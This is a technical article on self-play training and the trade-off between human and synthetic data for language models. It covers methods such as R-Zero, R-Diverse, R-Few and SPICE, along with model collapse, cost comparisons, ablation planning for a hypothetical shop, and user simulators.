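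*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, which introduced a method called R-Few in December 2025, attributes such declines to two processes. In *concept drift*, the model trains on its own errors and biases, which reinforces them. In *diversity collapse*, the questions converge on a few familiar types. The R-Few team measured the variety of R-Zero's questions by counting distinct two-word sequences, and the score fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only because the questions had become extremely long, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs. The questions also kept getting harder for a fixed model to answer, which the team attributes to length too, although it didn't test short and long versions of the same question.

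R-Zero already has a penalty for repetition, which clearly helps, since the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 45.8 without it. Li and colleagues explain that this isn't enough because the penalty compares each question only with others in the same batch, so the challenger can reuse questions from earlier rounds. The penalty also compares only the wording. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits requires the same reasoning as one about vehicles and their wheels, but the two share few words.

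R-Diverse addresses both weaknesses. A coding model first turns each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, so the animal puzzle and the vehicle puzzle become nearly the same function. The system then compares each new function with those from all earlier rounds. If $m$ is its similarity to the closest one and $a$ its average similarity to all of them, the penalty is

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\, a - 0.25)$$

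A question with $m = 0.9$ and $a = 0.35$ loses $0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25$. The first term discourages copies of a particular question, and the second discourages questions from a crowded area. The questions now change more between rounds, so the solver spends 30% of its training on old ones to avoid forgetting them.

| Maths average | R-Zero, 4B | R-Diverse, 4B | R-Zero, 8B | R-Diverse, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
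| Before training | 42.6 | 42.6 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| After three rounds | 49.1 | 50.7 | 54.7 | 55.4 |
| After five rounds | 42.9 | 52.6 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

At three rounds R-Diverse was only slightly better, so its main advantage is that it kept improving. Removing the comparison with earlier rounds lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's final score to 49.6, and comparing questions by wording again lowered it to 50.5. Many of R-Diverse's new questions were still old ones in a different form. When GPT-4o compared new questions with their closest predecessors, the share it judged to be repeats fell from 59% to 53% by the end for R-Diverse and rose from 71% to 84% for R-Zero.

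R-Diverse also needs questions that can be written as procedures, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may not work for subjects that are hard to formalise. For example, it isn't clear what function would represent a customer who has thrown the box away.

### When the answers narrow

The solver can narrow too, even if the questions stay varied. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, studied this without a challenger, using existing maths problems with the answers removed. They started from TTRL, the standard method, which trains the model towards its own majority answer. After training on a large set of problems, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 75.4% of the MATH test in a single attempt, up from 67.4%. But the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.6% to 86.9%. It had become more reliable on problems it could already solve but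 had lost some it used to solve occasionally.

Those occasional successes matter because the next vote can only choose among answers that the model still gives. Zhou and colleagues designed EVOL-RL to preserve them. Answers that agree with the majority get a reward between 0.5 and 1, and the others get between −1 and −0.5. Within each group, the reward is higher for reasoning that differs from the other attempts. A minority answer therefore always scores below a majority answer, but unusual reasoning reduces its penalty. Two changes to the training algorithm also help to keep the attempts varied.

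The difference was largest when the model trained on just 30 competition problems from 2024 and took the 2025 competition as a test:

| Training | Right in a single attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| TTRL | 4.6% | 18.5% |
| EVOL-RL | 17.1% | 42.0% |

In another run, the researchers looked at problems on which the majority answer was wrong. Between the 40th and 105th training steps, the share of these problems with at least one right answer among the attempts fell from 45.1% to 38.3% under TTRL and rose from 45.3% to 55.5% under EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL still rewards the wrong majority answer in these cases, so it only keeps a later correction possible.

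The same changes also helped when a program checked every answer against the true one. The share of 2024 competition problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by 12.7 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore also seems to make a model's answers less varied, and better grading alone would not fully prevent this.

### Adding a small set of human questions

R-Few keeps the challenger and the solver but adds **anchor data**, a small amount of human data that stays in the training loop to stop the generated tasks from drifting. The anchor data comes from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. One version of R-Few uses a random 1% of the questions (about 2,300), and the other uses 5% (about 11,600).

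The challenger is given zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. It sometimes gets none so that it can still explore freely. The solver trains on both generated and human questions that it gets right about 30% to 70% of the time. On the human questions it earns an extra reward, with a weight of 2, for giving the answer in the dataset, so the anchors supply some correct answers as well as example questions.

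The prompt also contains human judgement, even when the challenger gets no examples. It requires a problem from any high-school or university subject that fewer than 30% of college students could solve.

The R-Few team averaged scores on nine tests of maths and general reasoning. They ran R-Zero themselves but copied the scores for Absolute Zero and SPICE from the paper on SPICE, a method that starts from documents.

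| Training | Human material in the loop | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | None | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | 2,300 questions | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | 11,600 questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | Documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Both sets of anchors helped both models. With the larger model, R-Few used 5% of the questions and slightly outscored General-Reasoner, which trained on all of them. With the smaller model, General-Reasoner scored well above R-Few. The R-Few team suggests that larger models make better use of the examples. Another likely reason is that the full set improved the larger model by only 6.1 points, compared with 12.4 for the smaller one, so R-Few had a smaller gain to match.

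R-Few's win over the full set depends on a single competition maths test, AMC, on which it scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without AMC, R-Few averages 54.8 and General-Reasoner 54.9. Matching the full set with a twentieth of the questions would still be impressive, but the table has no row for a model trained on the 11,600 questions without self-play. Such a model might have come close too, in which case the result would be stronger evidence of redundancy in WebInstruct than of the value of self-play.

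The experiments also don't show whether the human examples help more through the challenger or the solver. The team tested R-Few without training the challenger, without a short warm-up that taught it the output format, and without selecting questions by difficulty. Each change lowered the maths average by 2 or 3 points, but none of these tests removed the human examples from only the challenger or only the solver.

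The description of the method has another gap. The text describes an alignment term that rewards the challenger for questions close in meaning to the human ones, but neither the printed reward formula nor the printed algorithm includes it. Without this term, the anchors influence the challenger only as examples in its prompt. Adding it would also train the challenger to imitate them, which could explain much of the method's stability. Reproducing the result requires knowing which version produced the scores.

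There is more direct evidence that anchors reduce drift. R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and equally varied throughout training, while R-Zero's kept getting longer. Anchors also affect what the model learns. When they came from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, although maths questions helped broadly. For the shop, a few hundred real refund requests would probably help more than the same number of general questions.

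### Documents instead of questions

*SPICE* (2025) presents a method in which the challenger reads a document from a large collection and writes a question whose answer is in the text. The solver has to answer without seeing the document, so the challenger knows something that the solver may not, an advantage that R-Zero's challenger lacks. The method also replaces the majority vote with an answer from an outside source.

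The challenger's reward depends on the variance $v$ of the solver's results. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, a question with pass rate $p$ has $v = p(1-p)$, which is highest at 0.25, when half of the answers are right. A valid question earns

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v - 0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.01}\right)$$

This is 1 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.28 at 0.9, so the target is much the same as R-Zero's.

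On these tests, documents did about as well as a few thousand questions. SPICE beat the 1% version of R-Few with both models. Against the 5% version, it was 0.7 points ahead with the smaller model and 1.3 behind with the larger one, where the two were practically equal on general reasoning (38.8 and 38.9) and R-Few's lead came entirely from maths. Because the SPICE scores come from another team's runs, these differences are too small to show which method is better.

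So texts can largely replace prompts when the goal is to answer exam questions, because a challenger can easily turn a fact in a text into a question. From the shop's returns policy, it could ask how long a customer has to return a coat, and find the correct answer in the policy. It would be much less likely to write about a leaking kettle with no box and no order number. This omission doesn't lower scores on the nine tests, because they consist of clear questions with definite answers and include no customers. SPICE also still relies on human data, since people wrote many of the documents.

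Other outside material can serve a similar purpose. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that use a search engine, and reports that they match or exceed strong supervised agents without any curated questions. For models that work with images, self-play usually needs some seed pictures. *MM-Zero* (2026) removes this need by having the model write code that draws the pictures, which brings back the advantages of code but limits training to pictures a program can draw.

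### Self-play as a source of information

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for the plateaus. A closed loop adds no information in the strict sense, since everything in it comes from the model's existing weights. But a model with limited computing power can't use everything its weights imply, just as someone who can multiply doesn't necessarily know the factors of 3,233. Self-play can turn some of that unused information into patterns the model can learn. On this view, progress stops when new tasks contain no patterns left to learn, either because the model already knows them or because the tasks are so hard they look random.

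To estimate how much a model can learn from a dataset, Liu and colleagues compare its prediction error on each token at first sight with its error after training:

$$\sum_{t} \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}(t)}{p_{\text{before}}(t)}$$

This adds up the fall in error over all tokens $t$. The model gives a token the probability $p_{\text{before}}$ just before first training on it, and $p_{\text{after}}$ once training is over. A token whose probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2 adds two bits. Random digits add nothing if the model only learns general patterns, because they remain as hard to predict as before. Easy text adds almost nothing, because the model could predict it from the start.

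Liu and colleagues applied this to puzzles like those in Absolute Zero. Puzzles that required the model to write a program contained the most learnable information, and stronger models set puzzles that contained more of it. But over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the puzzles fell into a few patterns. Zhao and colleagues had seen a similar problem, in which the model drifted towards trivial programs that return their input.

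Three remedies have been proposed. The first is to pass the solver's improvements back to the model that sets and checks the tasks, so that it keeps up. The second is to increase the model's size or reasoning time as the tasks become richer. The third is to have the system look for outside information that suits its current weaknesses, because a fixed set of documents eventually becomes routine.

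The diagnosis is plausible, but the claim in the title is stronger than the evidence. The experiments are small, and none tests the three remedies together. R-Diverse improved for five rounds with a model of fixed size and no documents, but five rounds are too few to show that the improvement could continue. The measure is new, and Liu and colleagues admit that learnable information need not be useful. For example, a thousand pages of invented spelling rules would contain plenty of learnable information without being useful. The argument fits contingent information, such as the shop's returns policy, which has to come from outside the loop.

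### Newer results

Much of the work from the second half of 2026 keeps R-Zero's reward and changes other parts of the method. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree, and *Learning What to Practice* (2026) uses a diagnosis of the solver to guide the next questions. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) starts with questions on a predefined list of topics and selects among altered versions of them instead of training the challenger, so somebody still has to choose the topics. According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), uncertainty is a poor guide for agents because a solver can be unsure about a question that requires no tools.

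The plateau persisted in November 2026, at least in small models. Yu and colleagues repeatedly trained two Qwen maths models on the models' own answers. By the third round, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. The experiment had no challenger, so a narrowing of questions can't explain the plateau. The researchers attribute it to errors accumulating in the models' answers.

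The outcome for a leading model is harder to predict. The declines reported here occurred in models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the larger models declined later and by less. Absolute Zero's gains also grew with size, up to 14 billion parameters. A leading model might therefore benefit from many more rounds of self-play. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that size delays the decline without preventing it, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting the behaviour of a model hundreds of times larger. Software may be a favourable case because tests can replace the vote, though short Python puzzles are much simpler than repairs to a real code repository.

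A developer can also avoid long loops. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026) uses each incoming question as a seed. The model writes five related problems with solutions, trains briefly on them, and then answers the original question. This raised the average maths score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 42.0 to 47.8, and of the 4-billion-parameter version from 34.5 to 41.7. The model starts afresh with every question, so errors can't build up across questions. But nothing checks the five solutions, and a model that doesn't know the shop's policy would write five refund cases with the same mistake.

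## Deciding how much human data to keep

The shop could use 200 real messages without training on any of them. It could show them to the generator as examples to expand, or have the refund manager read them and write a specification, such as a list of common complaints and the details customers leave out. It could also add the messages to the training set beside the generated ones. A paper's claim that a dataset is 95% synthetic covers only the training set, and the generator may still have relied on thousands of human examples. R-Few's 1% and 5% are harder to interpret because its human questions served as both examples and training data.

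### Replacing human examples

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) reports the best-known replacement experiment, which used eight existing datasets. In four, a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and in the other four it answers a question about a passage. For each original example, GPT-3.5 wrote a synthetic one about the same passage, using three human examples as a guide. Ashok and May then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B several times on the same number of examples, each time replacing more of the human examples with synthetic ones. They tested every version on the original test questions. The table gives the question-answering results as BLEU scores, which measure how closely the wording matches the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

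| Synthetic share | CoQA | FairytaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 18.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

Replacing 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and the score on ROPES improved. Replacing the last 10% lowered scores by between 4.6 and 26.3 points. Most of the claim-checking datasets followed the same pattern.

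Ashok and May then looked more closely at the fully synthetic end of the range, using 5,000 training examples for most datasets. Changing 125 of them from synthetic to human raised the average score over three runs from 19.1 to 38.4 on CoQA, from 28.4 to 36.9 on FairytaleQA, from 59.6 to 69.5 on ROPES and from 35.2 to 37.4 on QAConv. Purely synthetic data also did worse than data with some human examples when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated it. With only 1,000 training examples, the results were much noisier and the human examples didn't always help.

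Some of the gain may come from the form of the answers. GPT-3.5 wrote longer answers than people did, and BLEU penalises extra words. On CoQA, the share of exact matches fell from 36.2% to 13.6% between 90% and 100% synthetic data. But one of the two looser measures, which accept an answer if one text contains the other, stayed at 58.2%. The model may often have given the right answer at the wrong length, which 125 examples could plausibly correct. This can't explain the claim-checking results, where the model answers only true or false.

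The sharp drop also disappeared when the test came from a different dataset than the training examples. Models trained on all-human data from two claim-checking datasets, FEVER and SciFact, scored 70.0% on a third dataset, WANLI. The score fell to 67.6%, 65.9%, 64.8% and 64.4% as the synthetic share rose to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. So human examples helped throughout, but the first few were unusually useful only when they resembled the test. For the shop, 125 of its own messages would probably help more than 125 from another company.

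Even the "100% synthetic" sets depended on people, who had written most of the passages and the examples in the prompts. The experiment therefore measured the value of human data in the training set, but not of human-written seeds.

Later results are more mixed, and they don't settle what would happen with a leading 2026 generator. *RadAnnotate* (2026) compares classifiers trained on equal-sized human and synthetic sets of radiology reports. The two performed almost equally on one of four labels, while adding 30% synthetic data to the human set slightly lowered the scores on three of the four. Lambert considers the matter largely decided in favor of synthetic data for the answers in fine-tuning sets, because strong models now write better answers than most people can provide at scale. His view and Ashok and May's results could both be right, because their human examples contained questions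 as well as answers, and a better generator can improve the answers without making the questions more like those users ask.

In pretraining, mixtures of human and synthetic data also tend to do best, but the best synthetic share varies. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that, of ten synthetic shares tested, about 30% worked best for web text rewritten in a higher-quality style. For text rewritten as questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% to 30% as models and datasets grew. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the best share of a different kind of synthetic text rose with model size, from 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 25% for a 6-billion-parameter one. However, 25% was the highest share tested with the larger model, so its best share could be higher.

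### The break-even price

Ashok and May also asked how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They trained models on synthetic sets of different sizes and fitted the curve

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \ln x$$

where $x$ is the number of examples and $y$ the score. Next they added 200 human examples to a synthetic set, measured the new score, and used the curve to find the size of a purely synthetic set with the same score.

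Suppose this takes $N$ additional synthetic examples. If a human example costs $c_h$ and a synthetic one $c_s$, the human examples are the cheaper choice when $200\,c_h < N c_s$, or

$$\frac{c_h}{c_s} < \frac{N}{200}$$

| Dataset | Mean $N$ | Break-even ratio | Median $N$ | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 1,155 | 6 | 237 | 1.2 |
| ROPES | 17,333 | 87 | 6,006 | 30 |
| WANLI | 17,671 | 88 | 16,905 | 85 |
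| FairytaleQA | 281,951 | 1,410 | 36,901 | 185 |

On WANLI, human examples are better value as long as each costs less than about 88 times as much as a synthetic one. The paper states this backwards, recommending human annotation if a *synthetic* example costs more than 73 times as much as a human one, even though human examples would already be better value at equal prices. The figure of 73 also doesn't match the paper's mean for WANLI.

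The ratios are rough because the curve turns small errors in the score into large errors in $N$. If doubling the data adds one point, then a score measured one point too high doubles the estimated size of the equivalent synthetic set. Ashok and May don't take the FairytaleQA figure literally. On FEVER, scores had nearly stopped rising with either kind of data, so human examples could add little. WANLI's "human" examples are partly synthetic, since people revised and labelled drafts written by GPT-3.

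A developer comparing the prices of human and synthetic data should use the price of a usable synthetic example. Suppose the refund manager can label a real message for $3 and the generator can write one for $0.02, a ratio of 150. That is above WANLI's break-even ratio, so the shop should buy generated messages. But if only 3,800 of 20,000 messages survive the filters, as in the earlier example, a usable one costs about $0.11. The ratio falls to about 29, which is below break-even, so the shop should buy real messages instead.

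### Spending a fixed budget

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. Each example is a pair of answers with a label for the better one. They put the cost of a human-labelled pair at $1.30. A synthetic pair, written by an 8-billion-parameter model and labelled by a 32-billion-parameter model, cost $0.01 to $0.02. For training a helpful assistant, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had another model judge how often the trained models' answers beat reference answers.

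At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data. But most of its benefit came within the first few hundred dollars, and at $1,000 one model's win rate for helpfulness had dropped from 87.6% to 79.4%. Results from human data improved slowly and became competitive only at $13,000. At that budget, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never matched synthetic data on summarising.

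Lambert's rule of thumb helps to explain these curves. He describes human preference data as noisy but not very biased, and synthetic preference data as consistent but biased. If each label has a systematic error $b$ and a random error of size $s$, the average of $n$ labels has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}$$

More labels reduce the second term but not the first. Adding synthetic labels therefore soon stops helping, while adding human labels continues to help. This assumes that the human labels are sound. One of the human datasets in the experiment, SHP, infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse. Reddit users may upvote a joke or an early comment more than useful advice.

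Banerjee and colleagues also tried mixtures at $13,000, and on average none beat the better of the two pure sources. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarising, the mixtures won 52% to 56% of comparisons, against 72% for the best synthetic set and 59% for the best human one. These mixtures contained far more human data than Ashok and May's, which may be why the results seem to conflict. Banerjee's team spent 95% to 99% of the money on people, so human pairs made up 13% to 44% of the helpfulness data and 22% to 60% of the summarising data. They tried no mixture near the 2.5% human share that helped Ashok and May's models so much. They also used a weak generator, and a better one might change the point at which synthetic data stops helping.

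### How many seeds a generator needs

Seeds can also work as a specification, and a developer may then need very few. *DataEvolver* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an existing dataset. A language model compares the raw data with a few excellent seed examples and writes a profile of the structure, format and quality the examples share. It then plans a series of cleaning and rewriting steps, tries them on a small sample, compares the output with the seeds and revises the plan. When the sample output is good enough, the system processes the whole dataset.

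Deng and colleagues normally used 20 seeds, and they repeated the experiment with two other sets of 20 and with a single set of 5. These are the results of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples, for four of their seven tests:

| Test | Raw data | 5 seeds | 20 seeds (mean) | Standard deviation across three sets of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 39.4 | 51.4 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
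| Harder science questions | 87.2 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 0.2 |
| Competition maths | 52.3 | 65.0 | 67.0 | 0.9 |
| Database queries (Spider) | 61.9 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 0.7 |

Five seeds gave most of the improvement. The losses of about 2 points on science and maths are larger than the variation among the sets of 20, so the extra seeds probably helped there. The experiment has no condition without seeds, so it can't show how much the first five contributed. The system also had thousands of raw examples to work on, and the seeds served mainly to show what a finished example should look like. The shop could also use a few seeds to turn its log into consistent training examples, but they wouldn't supply complaints that are missing from the log.

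A written specification can make the number of seeds matter even less. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (Truong, Johnson and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to generate test questions for chatbots that social workers ask for help with classroom situations. The specification, which six social workers helped refine, has eight fields, including who uses the chatbot, what every prompt contains, and which people and behaviours can appear. The researchers then generated sets of 100 prompts with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two smaller models, using up to 16 seeds.

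With the specification, the number of seeds barely affected the quality of the prompts, even when there were none. A simpler method, which gave the generator a two-sentence description and some seeds, improved with more seeds. A separate test of the fields measured coverage, the share of relevant combinations of people and behaviours that the prompts included. Including seeds lowered coverage by 3.4% on average, and Truong and colleagues suspect this is because the generator stayed too close to the examples. The description of the users took little effort to write but raised the realism of the content by about 12%.

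Coverage is a somewhat circular measure here, because it counts combinations from the specification, and only one of the methods gave the specification to the generator. The social workers' opinions are more independent, and five of the six preferred the prompts from the specification. They found the situations from both methods realistic but said they would not ask a chatbot about some of them. One prompt from the simpler method concerned a teacher who didn't help a child open a snack. This does happen in classrooms, but a social worker would usually look for a wider pattern before asking for advice.

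This study measured the prompts but did not train a model on them. It also replaced seeds with another kind of human work, since the specification drew on an earlier study and several rounds of comments from social workers. Likewise, the refund manager might gain more from spending a morning describing the shop's customers in detail than from choosing another hundred messages.

### Model collapse

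The amount of human data matters more when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is enough to show why. Suppose a model consists only of a mean and a variance. Draw 100 numbers from it, calculate the mean and variance of the sample, use these as the next model, and repeat. If the variance calculation divides by 100, as the standard maximum-likelihood fit does, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is

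$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

of the original. This average is kept high by a few lucky runs, and in a typical run only about 13% remains.

Rare cases disappear first. If 1% of the shop's customer messages are about a recalled product, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. A model trained only on a sample without them would have no examples of recall questions to learn from, so its output would not bring them back.

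Shumailov and colleagues described this process in 2023 in *The Curse of Recursion*. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers can avoid it by adding each generation of data to the earlier data instead of replacing it. The bell curve shows how much difference this makes. If every fit uses all the numbers so far, starting with the 100 original ones, the $k$th fit has $100k$ numbers and multiplies the expected variance by

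$$1 - \frac{1}{100k^2}$$

These losses shrink so quickly that their total stays small. Adding a few new human samples in each round also helps:

| Data for each new fit | Expected variance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the previous model | 37% |
| 99 from the previous model and 1 new human sample | 68% |
| 90 from the previous model and 10 new human samples | 95% |
| All samples so far, including the 100 original human ones | 98% |

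A real generator also has its own biases, such as the preference for typical answers, which more samples would not remove. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) summarises later research as suggesting that the outcome depends on how developers generate the data as well as on how much human data they keep. Lambert associates collapse mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model. He thinks developers can largely prevent it by using human data and several different generators, removing duplicates, and applying strong filters.

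Proskurina and colleagues' own experiment suggests that average scores can miss early damage. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the openings of 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and had it write the rest. The finished text was 92% synthetic on average with 5-token openings and 38% with 50-token openings. Over this range, the length of the opening made little difference to how closely the generated text resembled human text. However, the training runs with human openings only used 30-token openings, so about 52% of the text was synthetic.

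The bias test compared how accurately the model identified the profession in biographies of men and of women. After training on human text, the combined gap across professions was 13.2 percentage points. One round of training on the half-synthetic biographies raised the gap to 15.8, while the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test barely changed (42.1 to 42.0). After five rounds, the gap was 19.4 and the MMLU score had fallen to 32.1. When each round started again from an earlier model, the gap still reached 17.9, but the MMLU score fell only to 39.1.

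The evidence for an early warning comes mainly from the first round, since general ability was falling quickly by the third. The model is also tiny, and training on the original human-written biographies had already raised the gap from 10.3 to 13.2. Still, the bias grew even though nearly half of every biography was human. The human half was always the opening, so the model supplied the later details. A dataset that is 50% human can therefore leave out the same kind of human information every time.

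### Whether processing can create information

There is a theoretical argument that generated data can never replace human data, because processing can't create information. It rests on the data processing inequality. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X; Z) \le I(X; Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $X$ be the behaviour of the shop's customers, $Y$ the seeds together with the generator, and $Z$ the generated messages. The generated messages can't contain more information about the customers than the seeds and the generator already did.

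Suppose a shop randomly chooses 175 customer messages and finds that 20% concern a wrong size. The standard error of that estimate is about 3 percentage points. If the shop uses a model to expand the set to 10,000 messages in the same proportions, then treats them all as real, the usual formula gives a standard error of only 0.4 points. But the shop knows no more about its customers than before, and only new messages from customers would make the estimate more accurate.

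Much like Liu and colleagues' account of self-play, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the standard theory assumes unlimited computing power, which no real model has. For example, a model that knows the returns policy might not work out what to refund when a customer paid half with a voucher and returns one of two items. Practice on worked cases can teach it to do this, even though the policy already determines every answer. The paper uses "epiplexity" to mean the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

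The inequality therefore limits what a model can learn about the shop's customers from generated data, but not how much it can improve by practising the policy. It also applies only while no new information enters the process, and the refund manager's choice of which answers to keep would count as new information.

### Where people are still necessary

Lambert expects synthetic data to dominate wherever models are more reliable than people. He thinks people remain essential for work at the limits of what models can do, for establishing which answers are correct, and for guiding training. For example, models can score answers cheaply, but people still have to create the benchmarks and the correct labels. The evidence on preference data is less clear. Academic studies often find that synthetic preferences work about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still treat their human preference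 data as a competitive advantage.

He estimates that one human preference costs $1 to more than $10, while one from a strong model costs less than a cent. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later. This is a practitioner's judgement, and he acknowledges that researchers have not established exactly where AI feedback is better. His advice fits the shop reasonably well. A model can write the replies, but the manager has to decide whether a customer without a box gets a refund, and only real customers can provide next month's messages.

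### Finding the right amount

None of the published percentages transfers directly to another task, so the shop has to run its own **ablation**, an experiment that removes or reduces one ingredient at a time. It could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 1,000 recent messages as a test, and never use them as seeds or training data. The manager decides the right result for each. If a model succeeds on 80% of them, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so a one-point difference between two models means little.
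2. Choose the generator, filters and grader, and keep them the same throughout.
3. Vary the seeds while keeping all human messages out of the training set. Try 0, 5, 20 and 175 seeds, each with and without a written specification. This shows whether the specification makes more seeds unnecessary.
4. Take the best of these methods and vary the human share of the training set. Try 0%, 1%, 2.5%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100%, with most of the steps near zero, where Ashok and May found the largest change. If the shop has too few messages for the higher shares, it can use a smaller training set for the whole comparison.
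5. Run each condition at least three times with different randomly chosen human messages, since a single lucky set could change the result.
6. Train one model on the human messages alone. If 125 messages do as well without the generated ones, the generator isn't adding anything.
7. Train another model on generated messages that a program has edited to match the length and format of the human ones. If this gives the same improvement, the human messages were mainly teaching format.
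8. Report the results for each type of complaint as well as the average, because a model can improve on broken appliances while it gets worse on gifts.

If the best result is at the end of the tested range, the shop should extend the range before drawing a conclusion. The 25% optimum for the 6-billion-parameter model is at the end of its range. The search over ten pretraining shares included no values between 20% and 50%, so its best value of about 30% can only be approximate.

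The comparisons in steps 3 and 4 hold the number of accepted training examples constant. To decide what to buy next, the shop also needs the cost of each point gained in success rate. Suppose another 1,000 labelled messages cost $3,000 and raise the success rate by 4 points, while another 20,000 usable generated ones cost $2,100 and raise it by 2. A point costs $750 with human data and $1,050 with generated data, so the shop should buy the human messages. It should repeat the calculation whenever it changes the generator and after each purchase, because the next thousand messages will probably add less.

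## Simulating a user in one conversation

When an agent in training asks for the order number missing from the kettle message, developers have a user simulator reply as the customer. A logged conversation can't supply this reply because it records only how the customer answered somebody else, and the next message in the log no longer fits if the agent asks a different question. The shop could pay people to play its customers, but a single pass through 10,000 tasks with eight attempts at each would take 80,000 conversations.

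### Building a simulated customer

The usual simulator is an ordinary chat model prompted with a goal and a profile. For the kettle, the goal would be to get a refund, and the prompt would list what the customer knows (their name, their email address, that the kettle leaks) and doesn't know (the order number). In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) used profiles with nine attributes, including age, personality, occupation and spending habits. After each reply from the assistant, they asked the simulator whether to end the conversation.

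One study compared 1,856 simulated conversations about trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill with 2,124 conversations by 146 people. The simulators tended to ask for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts, while people more often worked step by step. The conditions weren't quite identical, since the people had a wider range of tasks and assistants.

Customer-service agents usually interact with the simulated user from τ-bench, which has airline and retail tasks and preceded τ²-bench. The simulator is a model prompted to reveal information gradually and not to make things up. It ends the conversation only when it has achieved its goal, according to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), while a real customer can also give up and leave.

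### Replacing the simulator with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Each of three separate groups covered every task, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same tasks using 31 simulators with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

They summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, the average of six components that each run from 0 to 100. Four of these describe behaviour and rely on counts, such as the share of messages with a polite phrase. If a count is $M$ for the simulator and $H$ for people, its score is

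$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. The fifth component measures the average gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people across five levels of task difficulty. The sixth compares answers to a survey about the agent.

The table shows the best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, and two small models trained specifically to imitate users. The scores for people come from comparing the three human groups with one another.

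| Component | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, variation | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 | 30.1 |
| Information | How much detail users give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 | 19.5 |
| Clarification | Questions, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 | 38.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 | 50.7 |
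| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 | 80.8 |
| Ratings | Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 | 61.6 |
| **User-Sim Index** | Average | **92.7** | **76.0** | **62.0** | **46.9** |

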